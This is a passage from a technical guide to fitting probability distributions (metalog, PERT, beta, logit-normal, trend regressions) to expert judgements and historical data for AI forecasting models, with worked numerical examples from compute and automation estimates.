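The first coefficient is the median, the second sets the width, and the third makes one side longer than the other. Since ln(0.9/0.1) is 2.197, the expert's three quantiles give three linear equations:

```
p = 0.5:   a1                          = 31
p = 0.9:   31 + 2.197·a2 + 0.879·a3    = 36
p = 0.1:   31 − 2.197·a2 + 0.879·a3    = 28

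adding the last two:        a3 = 2 / 1.758 = 1.14
subtracting the last two:   a2 = 8 / 4.394 = 1.82
```

No numerical search is needed, and a program can draw samples straight from the quantile formula, as it can for the log-uniform.

The result is a valid distribution only if Q(p) always rises with p. A formula in which the 60th percentile was lower than the 50th would imply a negative probability density. Differentiating gives

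```
p(1 − p) · Q′(p) = a2 + a3 · [ (p − 0.5) + p(1 − p) · ln(p/(1 − p)) ]
```

The bracket always lies between −0.6 and 0.6, so the slope is positive everywhere if a2 is positive and the absolute value of a3 is less than 1.667 times a2. Here the ratio is 0.63, so the fit is valid. For a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile, this condition means that the median must be more than a sixth of the way in from either end of the interval. With the same interval, any median between 10^29.4 and 10^34.6 would have given a valid fit.

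The tails come straight from the formula, using ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.595:

```
1st percentile:    31 − 1.82 × 4.595 + 1.14 × 0.49 × 4.595 = 25.2
99th percentile:   31 + 1.82 × 4.595 + 1.14 × 0.49 × 4.595 = 41.9
```

These are the numbers to show the expert, who can then judge whether there is really a 1% chance that the milestone needs less than 10^25.2 FLOP and a 1% chance that it needs more than 10^41.9. The upper figure is beyond Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution.

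Suppose the expert finds the upper tail too high and says the 99th percentile should be 10^40. Adding a fourth term, a4 · (p − 0.5), lets the curve pass through all four points, and the result is still a valid distribution. But the 1st percentile also moves, from 10^25.2 to 10^27.1, although the expert said nothing about the low end, so the modeller has to show the expert both tails again after every revision.

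### Adding bounds

The basic metalog covers all real numbers. For a quantity with a lower limit L, the modeller fits the same formula to ln(x − L) and converts back, as SAS's *What is the metalog distribution?* (2023) explains. For a quantity with both a lower limit L and an upper limit U, the modeller fits it to ln((x − L)/(U − x)). The fit to powers of ten above is a semi-bounded metalog in FLOP, with a lower limit of zero.

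The same method solves the problem with FutureSearch's medians. For the gap "working without external feedback", a metalog with a lower limit of zero matches both the interval of 1.7 to 58 months and the stated median of 18.3 months. The lognormal had a median of 9.9 months, which made the typical delay too short. Its upper tail was also longer than the stated median suggests, with a 99th percentile of 245 months compared with 153 for the metalog.

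Adding a bound at one end of a distribution can greatly change the tail at the other end. Suppose the expert on compute rules out requirements below 10^27 FLOP and leaves the three quantiles unchanged. Fitting a metalog to the logarithm of (exponent − 27) raises the 99th percentile from 10^41.9 to 10^46.0 FLOP, even though the expert has given no new information about high requirements. The extra logarithm stretches the upper tail, which is easy to miss because the fit still passes through every stated quantile. Adding an upper limit of 10^45 FLOP lowers the 99th percentile to 10^41.1.

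### Other families through the same points

Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025) review the main alternatives to the metalog in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*. Myerson proposed one of the earliest in 2005, a lognormal that can be shifted or reflected during fitting. Replacing its underlying normal distribution with a logistic one gives the shifted log-logistic, which *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) fits to three quantiles from experts. In 2017, Hadlock and Bickel built a third family from Norman Johnson's older system of transformed normal distributions. It has semi-bounded and bounded versions, and the user supplies the limits.

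Unlike the metalog, the Johnson-based family yields a valid distribution for any three increasing quantiles inside the limits, provided the probabilities are symmetric, such as 10%, 50% and 90%. It can't take a fourth quantile or an asymmetric set such as the 10th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Perepolkin and colleagues recommend the metalog for those cases because none of the other families they compare can handle them.

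All the distributions in the next table pass exactly through 10^28, 10^31 and 10^36 FLOP. The limits and percentiles are powers of ten.

| Family, fitted to the exponent | Limits | 1st percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metalog | none | 25.2 | 41.9 |
| Myerson | 23.5 (implied) | 26.5 | 42.5 |
| Shifted log-logistic | 23.5 (implied) | 26.1 | 45.3 |
| Metalog, semi-bounded | 27 | 27.2 | 46.0 |
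| Johnson-based, semi-bounded | 27 | 27.3 | 40.7 |
| Metalog, bounded | 27 and 45 | 27.2 | 41.1 |

The families hardly differ between the stated points, where their 75th percentiles all lie between 10^33.2 and 10^33.5, but their 99th percentiles differ by more than 5 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the slowest 1% of runs differ by more than ten years. The two semi-bounded fits differ the most, even though they use the same quantiles and the same limit. The Myerson and log-logistic fits also have a hard lower limit of 10^23.5, which comes from the arithmetic rather than from the expert.

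A test against known answers leads to the same conclusion. The log-uniform, lognormal and log-Laplace distributions fitted earlier to an interval of 10^28 to 10^36 FLOP share a median of 10^32. If one of them is an expert's true belief and the modeller is given only the median and the two ends of the interval, the three-term metalog has a 99th percentile of 10^40.4 in every case. The true values are 10^36.9, 10^39.3 and 10^41.7 respectively. Perepolkin and colleagues note that 10 to 15 terms are enough to approximate a distribution of almost any shape, but fitting that many terms takes many more quantiles than experts usually give.

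One way to learn more about the tails is to ask about them. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) starts with an expert who gives only a median and quartiles (the 25th and 75th percentiles). A normal distribution, a Student-t and a Cauchy, whose tails are heavier still, all fit these answers. The expert then adds the 10th and 90th percentiles. How much that helps depends on which families are in contention. If the quartiles are 2 orders of magnitude either side of the median, the distances above the median are:

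| Family | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.8 OOM | 6.9 OOM |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 4.1 OOM | 9.3 OOM |
| Cauchy | 6.2 OOM | 64 OOM |

A stated 90th percentile of about 4 would rule out the Cauchy, but it wouldn't distinguish between the other two distributions, because few experts can tell 3.8 from 4.1. Perepolkin and colleagues suggest comparing another quantile from the expert with the fitted curve's value. If the expert's value is more extreme, the modeller can switch to a family with heavier tails, even if the new curve doesn't match that value exactly.

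### Too many terms

Experts round their answers, so a distribution that matches every stated quantile exactly also fits the rounding errors. This is a risk with the metalog, which accepts any number of terms and so lets analysts ask for more quantiles and match them all.

Suppose the expert on compute adds quartiles of 10^30 and 10^33 FLOP to the original three points. The three-term curve has quartiles of 10^29.3 and 10^33.3, so each new quartile is within one order of magnitude of the curve's. A five-term metalog passes through all five points and is valid, but its 1st percentile is 10^19.2 FLOP, compared with 10^25.2 for the three-term curve. This is about 60 million times less than the largest training run in the toy model. Fitting only three terms to the five points by least squares gives a 1st percentile of 10^25.5.

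If the quartiles are 10^29 and 10^34 instead, the five-term fit isn't a valid distribution. The fitted curve peaks near the 96th percentile and then falls, so the 99th percentile (10^35.9) is below the 90th (10^36). The answers are reasonable and describe someone who spreads probability fairly evenly between 10^28 and 10^36. Fitting three terms by least squares gives a valid curve that misses the stated points by at most half an order of magnitude.

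SAS shows the same problem with metalogs fitted to one dataset, where the density develops a second peak at six terms and becomes negative at nine. SAS advises checking that every fit is valid and using fewer terms if it isn't. That check wouldn't have caught the fit with a 1st percentile of 10^19.2, which is another reason to look at the tails. A second peak is also suspect unless the expert holds two competing hypotheses.

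### Gamma curves in surveys of AI researchers

The most widely cited elicited forecasts of AI progress come from surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 of them in autumn 2023. For each milestone, half of the respondents gave the number of years in which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of becoming feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

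Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, which covers positive waiting times and has a shape and a scale parameter, to each person's three answers. They then averaged the individual probabilities for each year to get a combined curve. The first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), used the same method with least-squares fits. In 2023 the combined curve gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

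A gamma distribution suits a typical answer to that question. The median responses for the three probabilities were 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma with a shape of 1.5 and a median of 20 years gives a probability of 10% within 5 years and 88% within 50.

A gamma distribution fitted by least squares does much worse for people whose forecasts have long tails, as Adamczewski (2024) found when reanalysing the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma gave 99.98%, which by Adamczewski's calculation multiplied the odds by 777. The least-squares rule causes this as much as the gamma family does. Turning a 90% answer into 100% adds only 0.01 to the squared error, the same as turning 50% into 60%, so the fit can match two points closely and the third very poorly. Adamczewski estimated informally that this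 produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data. Using log loss removed the worst cases, because its penalty grows without limit as the fitted probability approaches 100%.

Adamczewski then tried other families, including the Weibull (another two-parameter family for waiting times), a generalised gamma with three parameters, and a proprietary family of smooth curves that pass exactly through all three points. None of them changed the combined forecast much. The headline dates in the reanalysis are nevertheless quite different:

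| Analysis | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, mean of respondents, all tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Gamma, mean of respondents, all occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Exact curves, median of respondents, both questions combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Most of the change comes from two other decisions: Adamczewski took the median of the individual curves instead of the mean, and merged the question about tasks with a similar one about occupations. Adamczewski rates the numerical effect of using the median as high and that of the exact curves as minimal. The wording of the questions also mattered a great deal. In the original analysis, the median wait for machines that can do every task was 17 years among people who named dates and 34 years among those who gave probabilities for fixed periods.

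Adamczewski suggests that hundreds of bad fits did so little damage because most of the fits were acceptable, but admits to not fully understanding the result. A modeller with only one expert can't rely on it, because there are no other curves to dilute a bad fit. If the fit turns the expert's 90% answer into 99.98%, the model uses 99.98%.

Even with quantiles from a large survey, the chance of an early arrival can depend on the distribution family. For machines that can do every task, respondents asked about fixed periods gave median probabilities of 10% within 10 years and 50% within 40. A lognormal curve through those two points gives a 0.8% chance of arrival within three years, a gamma gives 1.8% and a Weibull gives 2.0%. The survey had no question about the first three years, so comparing such a curve with events since 2023 partly tests the analysts' choice of family.

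In a later survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the US public when AI systems would have subjective experience. They had planned to use gamma distributions but decided that two parameters couldn't represent three answers. They first tried a metalog with a lower limit of zero and moved on to other families when it failed. A fit had to come within one year of each stated date or, for one of the families, within one percentage point of each stated probability.

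| Family, in the order tried | Respondents fitted |
|---|---|
| Metalog | 812 |
| Johnson-based | 18 |
| Mixture of three skewed normals | 90 |
| Shifted lognormal | 194 |
| None | 109 |

The metalog could be fitted to only two-thirds of the respondents' answers. Its validity condition probably explains some of the failures. For instance, no three-term metalog with a lower limit of zero fits the answers of someone who gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 1,000, because the median is too close to the 10th percentile on a logarithmic scale. The Johnson-based family can fit these answers, but Dreksler and colleagues used it only for respondents who gave dates for fixed probabilities.

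The mixture of three skewed normals has twelve parameters and had to match only three answers, so passing the test is very weak evidence about the rest of the curve. The combined distributions exclude the 109 people (8.9%) whose answers no family fitted. If those people tended to hold unusual views, such as a near-even chance soon and a very long tail after that, excluding them would make the respondents as a group look more conventional than they were.

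## Distributions for quantities with a minimum and a maximum

The waiting times in those surveys have no upper limit, but many inputs to AI forecasting models do. The share of research tasks that AI can do, the share of recent AI progress that came from better software, and the probability that a trend will continue all lie between 0 and 1. An unbounded distribution can produce impossible values. For example, a normal distribution with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1 puts 16% of its probability above 1.

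### Triangular and PERT distributions

The triangular and PERT distributions both need a minimum a, a most likely value m (the mode) and a maximum b. The triangular density rises linearly from a to m, then falls linearly to b. The PERT density is a smooth hump. PERT is a beta distribution stretched to run from a to b. The beta density for a quantity z between 0 and 1 is proportional to z^(α−1) · (1 − z)^(β−1).

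```
Triangular    mean = (a + m + b) / 3
              P(X > x) = (b − x)² / ((b − a)(b − m))    for x above m

PERT          α = 1 + 4(m − a)/(b − a)
              β = 1 + 4(b − m)/(b − a)
              mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6
```

*Common Probability Distributions*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's guidance for cost estimators, lists the triangular, beta and uniform distributions among the five most common choices. It describes the five as generally sufficient, given the quality of the information that interviews produce.

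Suppose an expert says that better software accounts for at least 0.1 of recent AI progress, most likely 0.3, and at most 0.9. The PERT distribution then has shape parameters α = 2 and β = 4. The uniform distribution in the table does not use the mode, 0.3.

| | Uniform | Triangular | PERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 80% interval | 0.18 to 0.82 | 0.23 to 0.68 | 0.19 to 0.57 |
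| Chance of exceeding 0.7 | 25% | 8.3% | 1.6% |
| Chance of exceeding 0.8 | 12.5% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 halves its distance to the maximum. The probability of exceeding the threshold falls to a half of its previous value under the uniform distribution, a quarter under the triangular and a fourteenth under PERT. A PERT distribution whose mode is far from the maximum gives very little probability to values near the maximum, which is easy to miss because the expert named the maximum as a possible value.

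This input matters in Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion. The earlier calculation for a constant pace gave a 17% chance of fitting ten years of AI progress into one, with software's share fixed at exactly half. With a share of s, ten years of AI progress takes 10/s years of software progress. Drawing s from the distributions above gives a chance of 16% for the uniform, 12% for the triangular and 8% for PERT. The choice of family changes the answer by a factor of two even though the expert's three numbers stay the same.

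### Where PERT came from

The name comes from a scheduling system that the US Navy began developing in January 1958 for Polaris, its submarine-launched missile programme. The Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) describes a plan with perhaps 5,000 events, linked by activities of uncertain length. Engineers gave an optimistic, a likely and a pessimistic time for each activity. To add up the times along a path through the plan, the team needed a mean and a variance for every activity.

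The team didn't want to use the likely time as the mean, since engineers often put it closer to the optimistic time than to the pessimistic one, and the schedule would have been too short. It set the standard deviation to a sixth of the range, a rough rule for distributions with one peak. It then assumed a beta distribution with that standard deviation and a peak at the likely time. The report says this choice was "dictated by intuition" because there was no evidence.

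These assumptions fix the mean, but calculating it requires solving a cubic equation. The team worked out the exact answer for five positions of the mode and found that a straight line came close to most of them. That line is (a + 4m + b)/6. For a range from 0 to 1:

| Mode | Exact mean | (a + 4m + b)/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.205 | 0.167 |
| 0.125 | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| 0.25 | 0.323 | 0.333 |
| 0.375 | 0.408 | 0.417 |
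| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The weight of 4 on the mode in the PERT formula for the mean is a shortcut for 1950s computers. It puts the mean a third of the way from the mode to the midpoint of the range. The PERT team thought a third seemed reasonable but wondered whether a quarter, a half or a tenth would be better. It planned to make the fraction adjustable and to revisit it once it could compare the estimates with actual activity times.

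Charles Clark, a co-author of the 1959 paper that made PERT public, wrote a letter, *The PERT Model for the Distribution of an Activity Time* (Clark, 1962), to answer the question analysts asked most often, which was where the claims about activity times came from. *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (1964) separated three sources of error: the beta assumption, the formulas for the mean and standard deviation, and the imprecision of the estimates. *Estimating the Mean and Variance of Subjective Distributions in PERT* (1975) repeated the complaint that there was no prior reason to expect a beta distribution, and offered formulas that depend less on the choice of distribution family.

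Today's PERT distribution uses the same formula for the mean but not the Navy's one-sixth rule for the standard deviation. In the software example, its standard deviation is 0.143, compared with 0.133 under that rule.

### How much weight should the mode get?

A modeller can adjust the 4. Wolfram's *PERTDistribution* documents a modified version in which a parameter λ replaces it in both α and β. In the software example, a λ of 2 gives a 5.8% chance of exceeding 0.7, the standard 4 gives 1.6%, and 8 gives 0.1%. At λ = 0 the distribution is uniform. The minimum, mode and maximum don't determine λ, so anyone who accepts the default makes a strong assumption about how concentrated the expert's beliefs are.

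One way to get this missing information is to ask an expert. In *A novel extension of the triangular distribution and its parameter estimation*, van Dorp and Kotz (2002) bend the triangle's straight sides with an exponent n. The distribution is uniform when n is 1 and triangular when n is 2, and higher values sharpen the peak. They suggest asking the expert how many times as important the most likely value is as either end of the range, and adding 1 to the answer to get n. An expert who considers them equally important gets a triangular distribution.

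An answer of 4 gives the same mean as PERT but a different tail. In the software example, the chance of exceeding 0.7 is then only 0.3%, a fifth of PERT's figure, although the minimum, mode and maximum also match. Experts probably can't say what "four times as important" means, either. A question about the chance of exceeding 0.7 is easier to understand, and the answer determines the shape just as well.

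### Stated bounds are rarely true bounds

The Navy Special Projects Office suggested describing the pessimistic time as a time that one in a hundred similar activities might need. It told engineers to leave out "acts of God", which included the failure of a research project that every expert had expected to succeed. Although the pessimistic time was not meant to be a maximum, the method used it as the upper end of the beta distribution, which gives longer times zero probability.

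If an expert gave 0.9 as the 99th percentile for the software share, both distributions would be narrower than the expert intended. The triangular distribution's 99th percentile is 0.83, and the PERT distribution's is 0.72.

METR's simplified timelines model has the same weakness. It draws every uncertain input independently from a triangular distribution, including the share of AI research and development that AI could automate in January 2026 (0.25 to 0.5) and labour's share of the returns to research inputs (0.12 to 0.35). The write-up gives neither the modes nor a reason for choosing the triangular distribution, and Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the whole project. If the mode is in the middle, the 80% interval for the automated share runs from 0.31 to 0.44, just over half the stated range. The distribution also gives zero probability to a share of 0.2, although nothing about AI research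 rules that value out.

Another input in the model shows how much such limits depend on who chooses them. It measures how slowly gains in effective compute turn into automation, and Kwa's range is 1.5 to 4.2. According to the write-up, his colleague David Rein would say 2.1 to 4.2. If the mode is in the middle of Kwa's range, about 10% of the draws fall below the lowest value that Rein considers plausible. This input matters more than the automated share, since METR found that it was one of the two inputs that delayed 99% automation the most.

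For a share, the only limits that hold by definition are 0 and 1. It is safer to use those as the bounds and ask for percentiles in between, following the same elicitation steps as for any other quantity. If the expert has already named a minimum and maximum, the modeller can ask them to imagine that the true value fell outside that range and explain how. If the explanation is plausible, the limit they named was a percentile. It is then useful to show the expert the probability that the fitted distribution gives to values outside the original range.

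Suppose the expert on software now gives 0.15 and 0.7 as the 10th and 90th percentiles. The chance of exceeding 0.7 is then 10%, six times the chance under PERT. A logit-normal distribution (described below) fitted to these two values puts 4% of its probability below the old minimum of 0.1 and 0.4% above the old maximum of 0.9.

Percentiles also give better estimates of the mean. *Better Estimation of PERT Activity Time Parameters* (1993) reports that alternative three-point formulas are several orders of magnitude more accurate than PERT's for beta distributions, and that experts can judge the required values more reliably. One such rule gives the median a weight of 0.63 and the 5th and 95th percentiles 0.185 each. For the PERT distribution in the software example, this rule gives the mean to within 0.001.

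### Beta distributions from counts

A beta distribution from 0 to 1 can describe uncertainty about a probability of success. If a forecaster starts with a uniform distribution and then observes s successes and f failures, the updated distribution is a beta with α = s + 1 and β = f + 1. For a given mean, the distribution is narrower when α + β is larger.

METR's automated share could be estimated this way. METR suggests measuring it from transcripts of people using coding agents, with one judge scoring success and another scoring difficulty. If agents succeeded on 12 of 40 sampled tasks, the result would be a beta with α = 13 and β = 29, a mean of 0.31 and an 80% interval of 0.22 to 0.40. That interval accounts only for sampling error. If the 40 tasks are easier than the rest of the work, or the judge is too generous, the true share could be well outside it, so a forecaster should usually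 widen the distribution by lowering both parameters.

### The logit-normal

The logit of a share x is the logarithm of its odds, ln(x/(1 − x)). It can take any value, and it is large and negative when x is close to 0 and large and positive when x is close to 1. A share is logit-normal if its logit is normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The modeller can find μ and σ from an 80% interval as for a lognormal, using logits instead of logarithms.

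Some models of automation lead directly to a logit-normal distribution. In METR's model, the logit of the automated share rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Kwa chose this partly because it is the simplest curve that stays between 0 and 1. He also expects that once AI automates more than half of the work, each further unit of progress will automate a constant fraction of what remains. If effective compute in some future year is lognormal and the other parameters are known, the automated share in that year is exactly logit-normal.

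When automated tasks take almost no time, automating a share f of tasks speeds up research by a factor of 1/(1 − f). This uplift minus one is f/(1 − f), the odds of f. A logit-normal distribution for f is therefore also a lognormal distribution for uplift minus one, and a forecaster can state whichever is easier. METR's range of 0.25 to 0.5 for the share corresponds to an uplift of 1.33 to 2. If we treat that range as an 80% interval, the median share is 0.37 and the median uplift is 1.58.

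A logit-normal share never reaches exactly 1, but the real share might. METR assumes that AI never automates all of AI research. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so AI reaches full automation at a finite level of capability. Kwa finds the 105% somewhat arbitrary. Davidson's takeoff model avoids the issue because one of its inputs is the effective compute gap between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them, as the AI Futures Project describes. That gap would be infinite on a logit scale.

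### Behaviour near 0 and 1

Close to zero, the beta density is proportional to x^(α−1). It falls to zero if α is above 1, approaches a positive constant if α is 1, and rises to infinity if α is below 1. The logit-normal density always falls to zero at both ends, faster than any power of x. In the next table, the two distributions in each pair have a median of 50% and the same 80% interval.

| 80% interval | Family | Below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
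|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 90% | Beta (α = β = 1, the uniform) | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% to 90% | Logit-normal (σ = 1.71) | 0.4% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 2.4% to 97.6% | Beta (α = β = 0.5) | 6.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 2.4% to 97.6% | Logit-normal (σ = 2.88) | 5.5% | 0.8% | 0.07% |

These differences hardly matter if a model uses the share itself, but they matter a great deal if it divides by the share or by one minus the share. With the uniform distribution in the first row, the mean uplift 1/(1 − f) is infinite, so the mean of a simulation does not converge however many draws it uses. The logit-normal in the second row gives a mean uplift of 5.3. The median uplift is 2 for both, which is another reason to report medians for a model like this.

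A wide logit-normal can also have two peaks, even though the normal curve behind it has only one. The logit squeezes all the large positive values into a narrow band below 1 and all the large negative ones into a band above 0. Setting the derivative of the density to zero shows when this happens:

```
peaks and dips:   logit(x) = μ + σ²(2x − 1)

two peaks if      σ² > 2   and   |μ| < σ²t − ln((1 + t)/(1 − t))
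where             t = √(1 − 2/σ²)
```

A logit-normal distribution with a median of 50% has two peaks if σ is above 1.41, which corresponds to an 80% interval wider than 14% to 86%. With σ = 2, it has two peaks if the median is between 26% and 74%. A beta distribution with a median of 50% becomes U-shaped only when its 80% interval is wider than 10% to 90%.

Just past the limit, the second peak makes little difference. The logit-normal with an interval of 10% to 90% peaks near 8% and 92%, but the density there is only about a quarter higher than in the middle. With an interval of 2.4% to 97.6%, the peaks are at 0.03% and 99.97%, which implies that the expert thinks the share is probably close to 0% or 100%. That can be a sensible view of a yes-or-no question that the forecaster expects to see settled. It would be a strange view of the share of progress due to software, so the modeller should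 check whether the expert meant to give such a wide interval.

### Distributions over probabilities

When an input is the probability of a one-off event, only the mean of its distribution affects the result. Suppose a model includes a possible government-imposed pause, and the forecaster thinks its probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the program draws one of these values in each run and uses it to decide at random whether the pause happens, the pause will happen in 50% of runs, just as if the forecaster had entered 50%.

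The spread of a distribution over an unknown probability starts to matter when that probability applies more than once. If a pause has the same probability in each of two years, and that probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the chance of pauses in both years is the average of 0.1² and 0.9², or 41%. Entering 50% for each year and treating the years as independent gives 25%.

Many forecasts of AI catastrophe multiply the probabilities of several steps, each conditional on the steps before it. For example, a forecast might have four steps, each with a probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the four draws are independent, the product has a mean of 6.25% but a median of only 0.8%, because two low values are enough to make it that small. A forecaster who has to bet on the catastrophe should use the mean instead of concluding from the median that the risk is below 1%,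 since the rare case in which every step is likely contributes most of the risk.

The assumption of independence has an even larger effect. If all four probabilities depend on one underlying fact, such as how hard it is to control advanced AI, they might all be 10% or all be 90%. The mean of the product is then 33%, more than five times as high, even though each step's distribution is the same. A modeller who replaces each step's probability with a distribution therefore also has to say how the steps are related, which can matter much more than choosing between a beta and a logit-normal.

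Lohn notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risks from AI, so experts often have to guess, and recommends that risk analysts also use ways of expressing uncertainty other than probabilities. Within a Monte Carlo model, the distribution over the product can still help analysts decide what to investigate. In the independent version of the example, learning that one step's probability is 90% raises the overall risk from 6.25% to 11.25%, and learning that it is 10% lowers the risk to 1.25%. A single figure of 50% for each step would not show how much the estimate could change with more information.

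## Turning a historical trend into an input distribution

Growth rates are among the few inputs to AI forecasting models with years of data. A forecaster can plot the efficiency or ability of past AI systems against their release dates, fit a line and estimate how fast the quantity doubled. But the line describes past growth, and the model needs a distribution for future growth. The standard error of the slope captures only part of the uncertainty about future growth.

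### From a slope to a doubling time

Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the forecaster starts by regressing the logarithm of the quantity on time. With logarithms to base 2, the slope g is in doublings a year:

```
log2(y) = a + g·t + e
standard error of g = s / √( Σ(t − t̄)² )
```

Here t is a system's release date in years, t̄ is the average date, e is the system's distance from the line, and s is the standard deviation of those distances. Suppose eleven systems came out at equal intervals over two years and s is 1.05 doublings. The slope's standard error is then 0.5 doublings a year. If the slope is 1.5 doublings a year and its error is normally distributed, the 95% interval runs from 0.52 to 2.48.

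If a model needs a doubling time in months, the modeler can convert these quantiles directly by dividing 12 by each one. The median becomes 12/1.5, or 8 months, and the ends of the interval become 12/2.48 and 12/0.52, or about 5 and 23 months. The interval is lopsided, extending about 3 months below the median and 15 above it.

If the model needs the level after five years, the number of doublings is 5g, which is normal with a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The gain is therefore lognormal:

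```
median gain     2^7.5 = 181
σ               2.5 × ln 2 = 1.73
mean gain       181 × e^(1.73²/2) = about 810
95% interval    2^2.6 to 2^12.4 = 6 to 5,400
```

Only 19% of draws exceed the mean, so the median is a much better guide to a typical run.

To estimate a waiting time, the modeller divides the remaining distance by the slope of the trend. In the toy model, a requirement of 10^31 FLOP is 4 orders of magnitude, or 13.3 doublings, beyond the largest run. At 1.5 doublings a year, the largest run would reach that size in 8.9 years, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 26 years.

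### Putting a normal distribution on the doubling time

Many people think in doubling times and would rather enter 8 months with a margin of error. The usual approximation for the standard error of a reciprocal gives 8 × 0.5/1.5, or 2.7 months. A modeller might instead fit a normal distribution to the ends of the 95% interval, 4.8 and 23 months. Both methods give a different forecast from the one the regression supports.

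| Distribution | Median doubling time | Below 4 months | Above 12 months | Median five-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal growth rate | 8 months | 0.1% | 16% | 181 |
| Normal doubling time, standard deviation 2.7 months | 8 months | 6.7% | 6.7% | 181 |
| Normal doubling time, fitted to the 95% interval | 14 months | 1.6% | 66% | 20 |

The shortcut makes a doubling time below 4 months about fifty times as likely as it should be, and it understates the chance of slow growth. About three draws in a thousand give a doubling time between zero and one month, which implies at least a 10^18-fold gain in five years. These draws make the mean gain infinite. Fitting the distribution to the interval instead keeps the extremes roughly right but moves the median from 8 months to 14.

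Both normal distributions also occasionally produce a negative doubling time. Small negative doubling times lie next to the small positive ones that represent explosive growth, so sorting the draws by doubling time puts them in the wrong order. Negative growth rates avoid this problem because they represent a shrinking quantity and lie next to slow growth on the scale.

### What the standard error leaves out

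The standard error measures how far the fitted slope might be from the true slope of a steady trend. Individual systems also scatter around the line, since some are better than others released in the same month. And the trend may speed up or slow down after the data end.

Slope error grows the further we extrapolate the trend, whereas scatter is the same size after one year as after five. To represent gradual change, we let the growth rate in the example rise or fall at the end of each year by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings a year. The next table shows the resulting uncertainty in the number of doublings.

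| Source of uncertainty | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the slope | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Scatter of one system around the line | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Gradual change in the growth rate | 0 | 1.6 |
| All three, if independent | 1.2 | 3.2 |

With all three, the 95% interval for the five-year gain widens from 6–5,400 to about 2–13,000. The median stays at 181, but the mean rises from 810 to about 2,000. Scatter belongs in the distribution only if the input is the efficiency of one particular system, such as the best one on a given date, rather than the average across many systems.

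A sudden break in the trend can matter more than any of these. The five-year gain is a factor of 23 if the growth rate halves after the first year, and about 12,000 if it doubles. The fitted line gives no probability for either change, and fitting a more flexible curve may not help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, so small differences in the early data can imply very different ceilings. The forecaster has to estimate the chance of a break by looking at what drives the growth, such as spending that cannot keep rising at the same pace.

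The regression estimates s from only eleven systems, so a Student-t distribution with nine degrees of freedom should replace the normal. The 95% interval for the doubling time then becomes 4.6 to 33 months.

A longer record reduces the standard error, even with no additional systems. Spreading the same eleven systems over four years instead of two would halve it to 0.25. But this assumes that growth was steady for all four years. A forecaster who chooses a long window in which the trend changed can therefore report a misleadingly small error.

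### Bootstrapping, confidence intervals and beliefs

When there is no simple formula for the error, analysts often use bootstrapping. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original one, allowing repeats, and fit the trend again. They repeat this perhaps a thousand times and use the middle 95% of the estimates as an interval.

The width of a bootstrap interval depends on what the analyst resamples. If ten models from one laboratory use the same techniques, drawing them separately treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence and makes the interval too narrow. Drawing each laboratory's models as a group avoids this. But bootstrapping cannot reveal an error that affects the entire dataset, because every resampled dataset contains it. It also doesn't account for a badly chosen curve or for changes after the last observation.

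A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples if its assumptions held. To treat it as a range that contains the slope with 95% probability, a forecaster needs a starting distribution for the slope. If the error is normal with a known size and the starting distribution is flat over growth rates, the 95% probability range matches the confidence interval. A flat distribution over doubling times would give a different range, as explained in the earlier discussion of units.

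Forecasters usually know something about the growth rate before they fit a trend. Suppose that trends in comparable technologies suggest growth of 1 doubling a year, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The fitted slope of 1.5 has the same standard deviation, so combining the two normal distributions gives a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.35. The median doubling time rises from 8 months to 9.6, and the 95% interval becomes 6 to 22 months.

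Experienced forecasters can depart much further from a trend. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compares the inputs to Cotra's 2020 model with forecasts from a 2022 tournament:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Doubling time of spending on the largest training run | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
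| Halving time of compute requirements through better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

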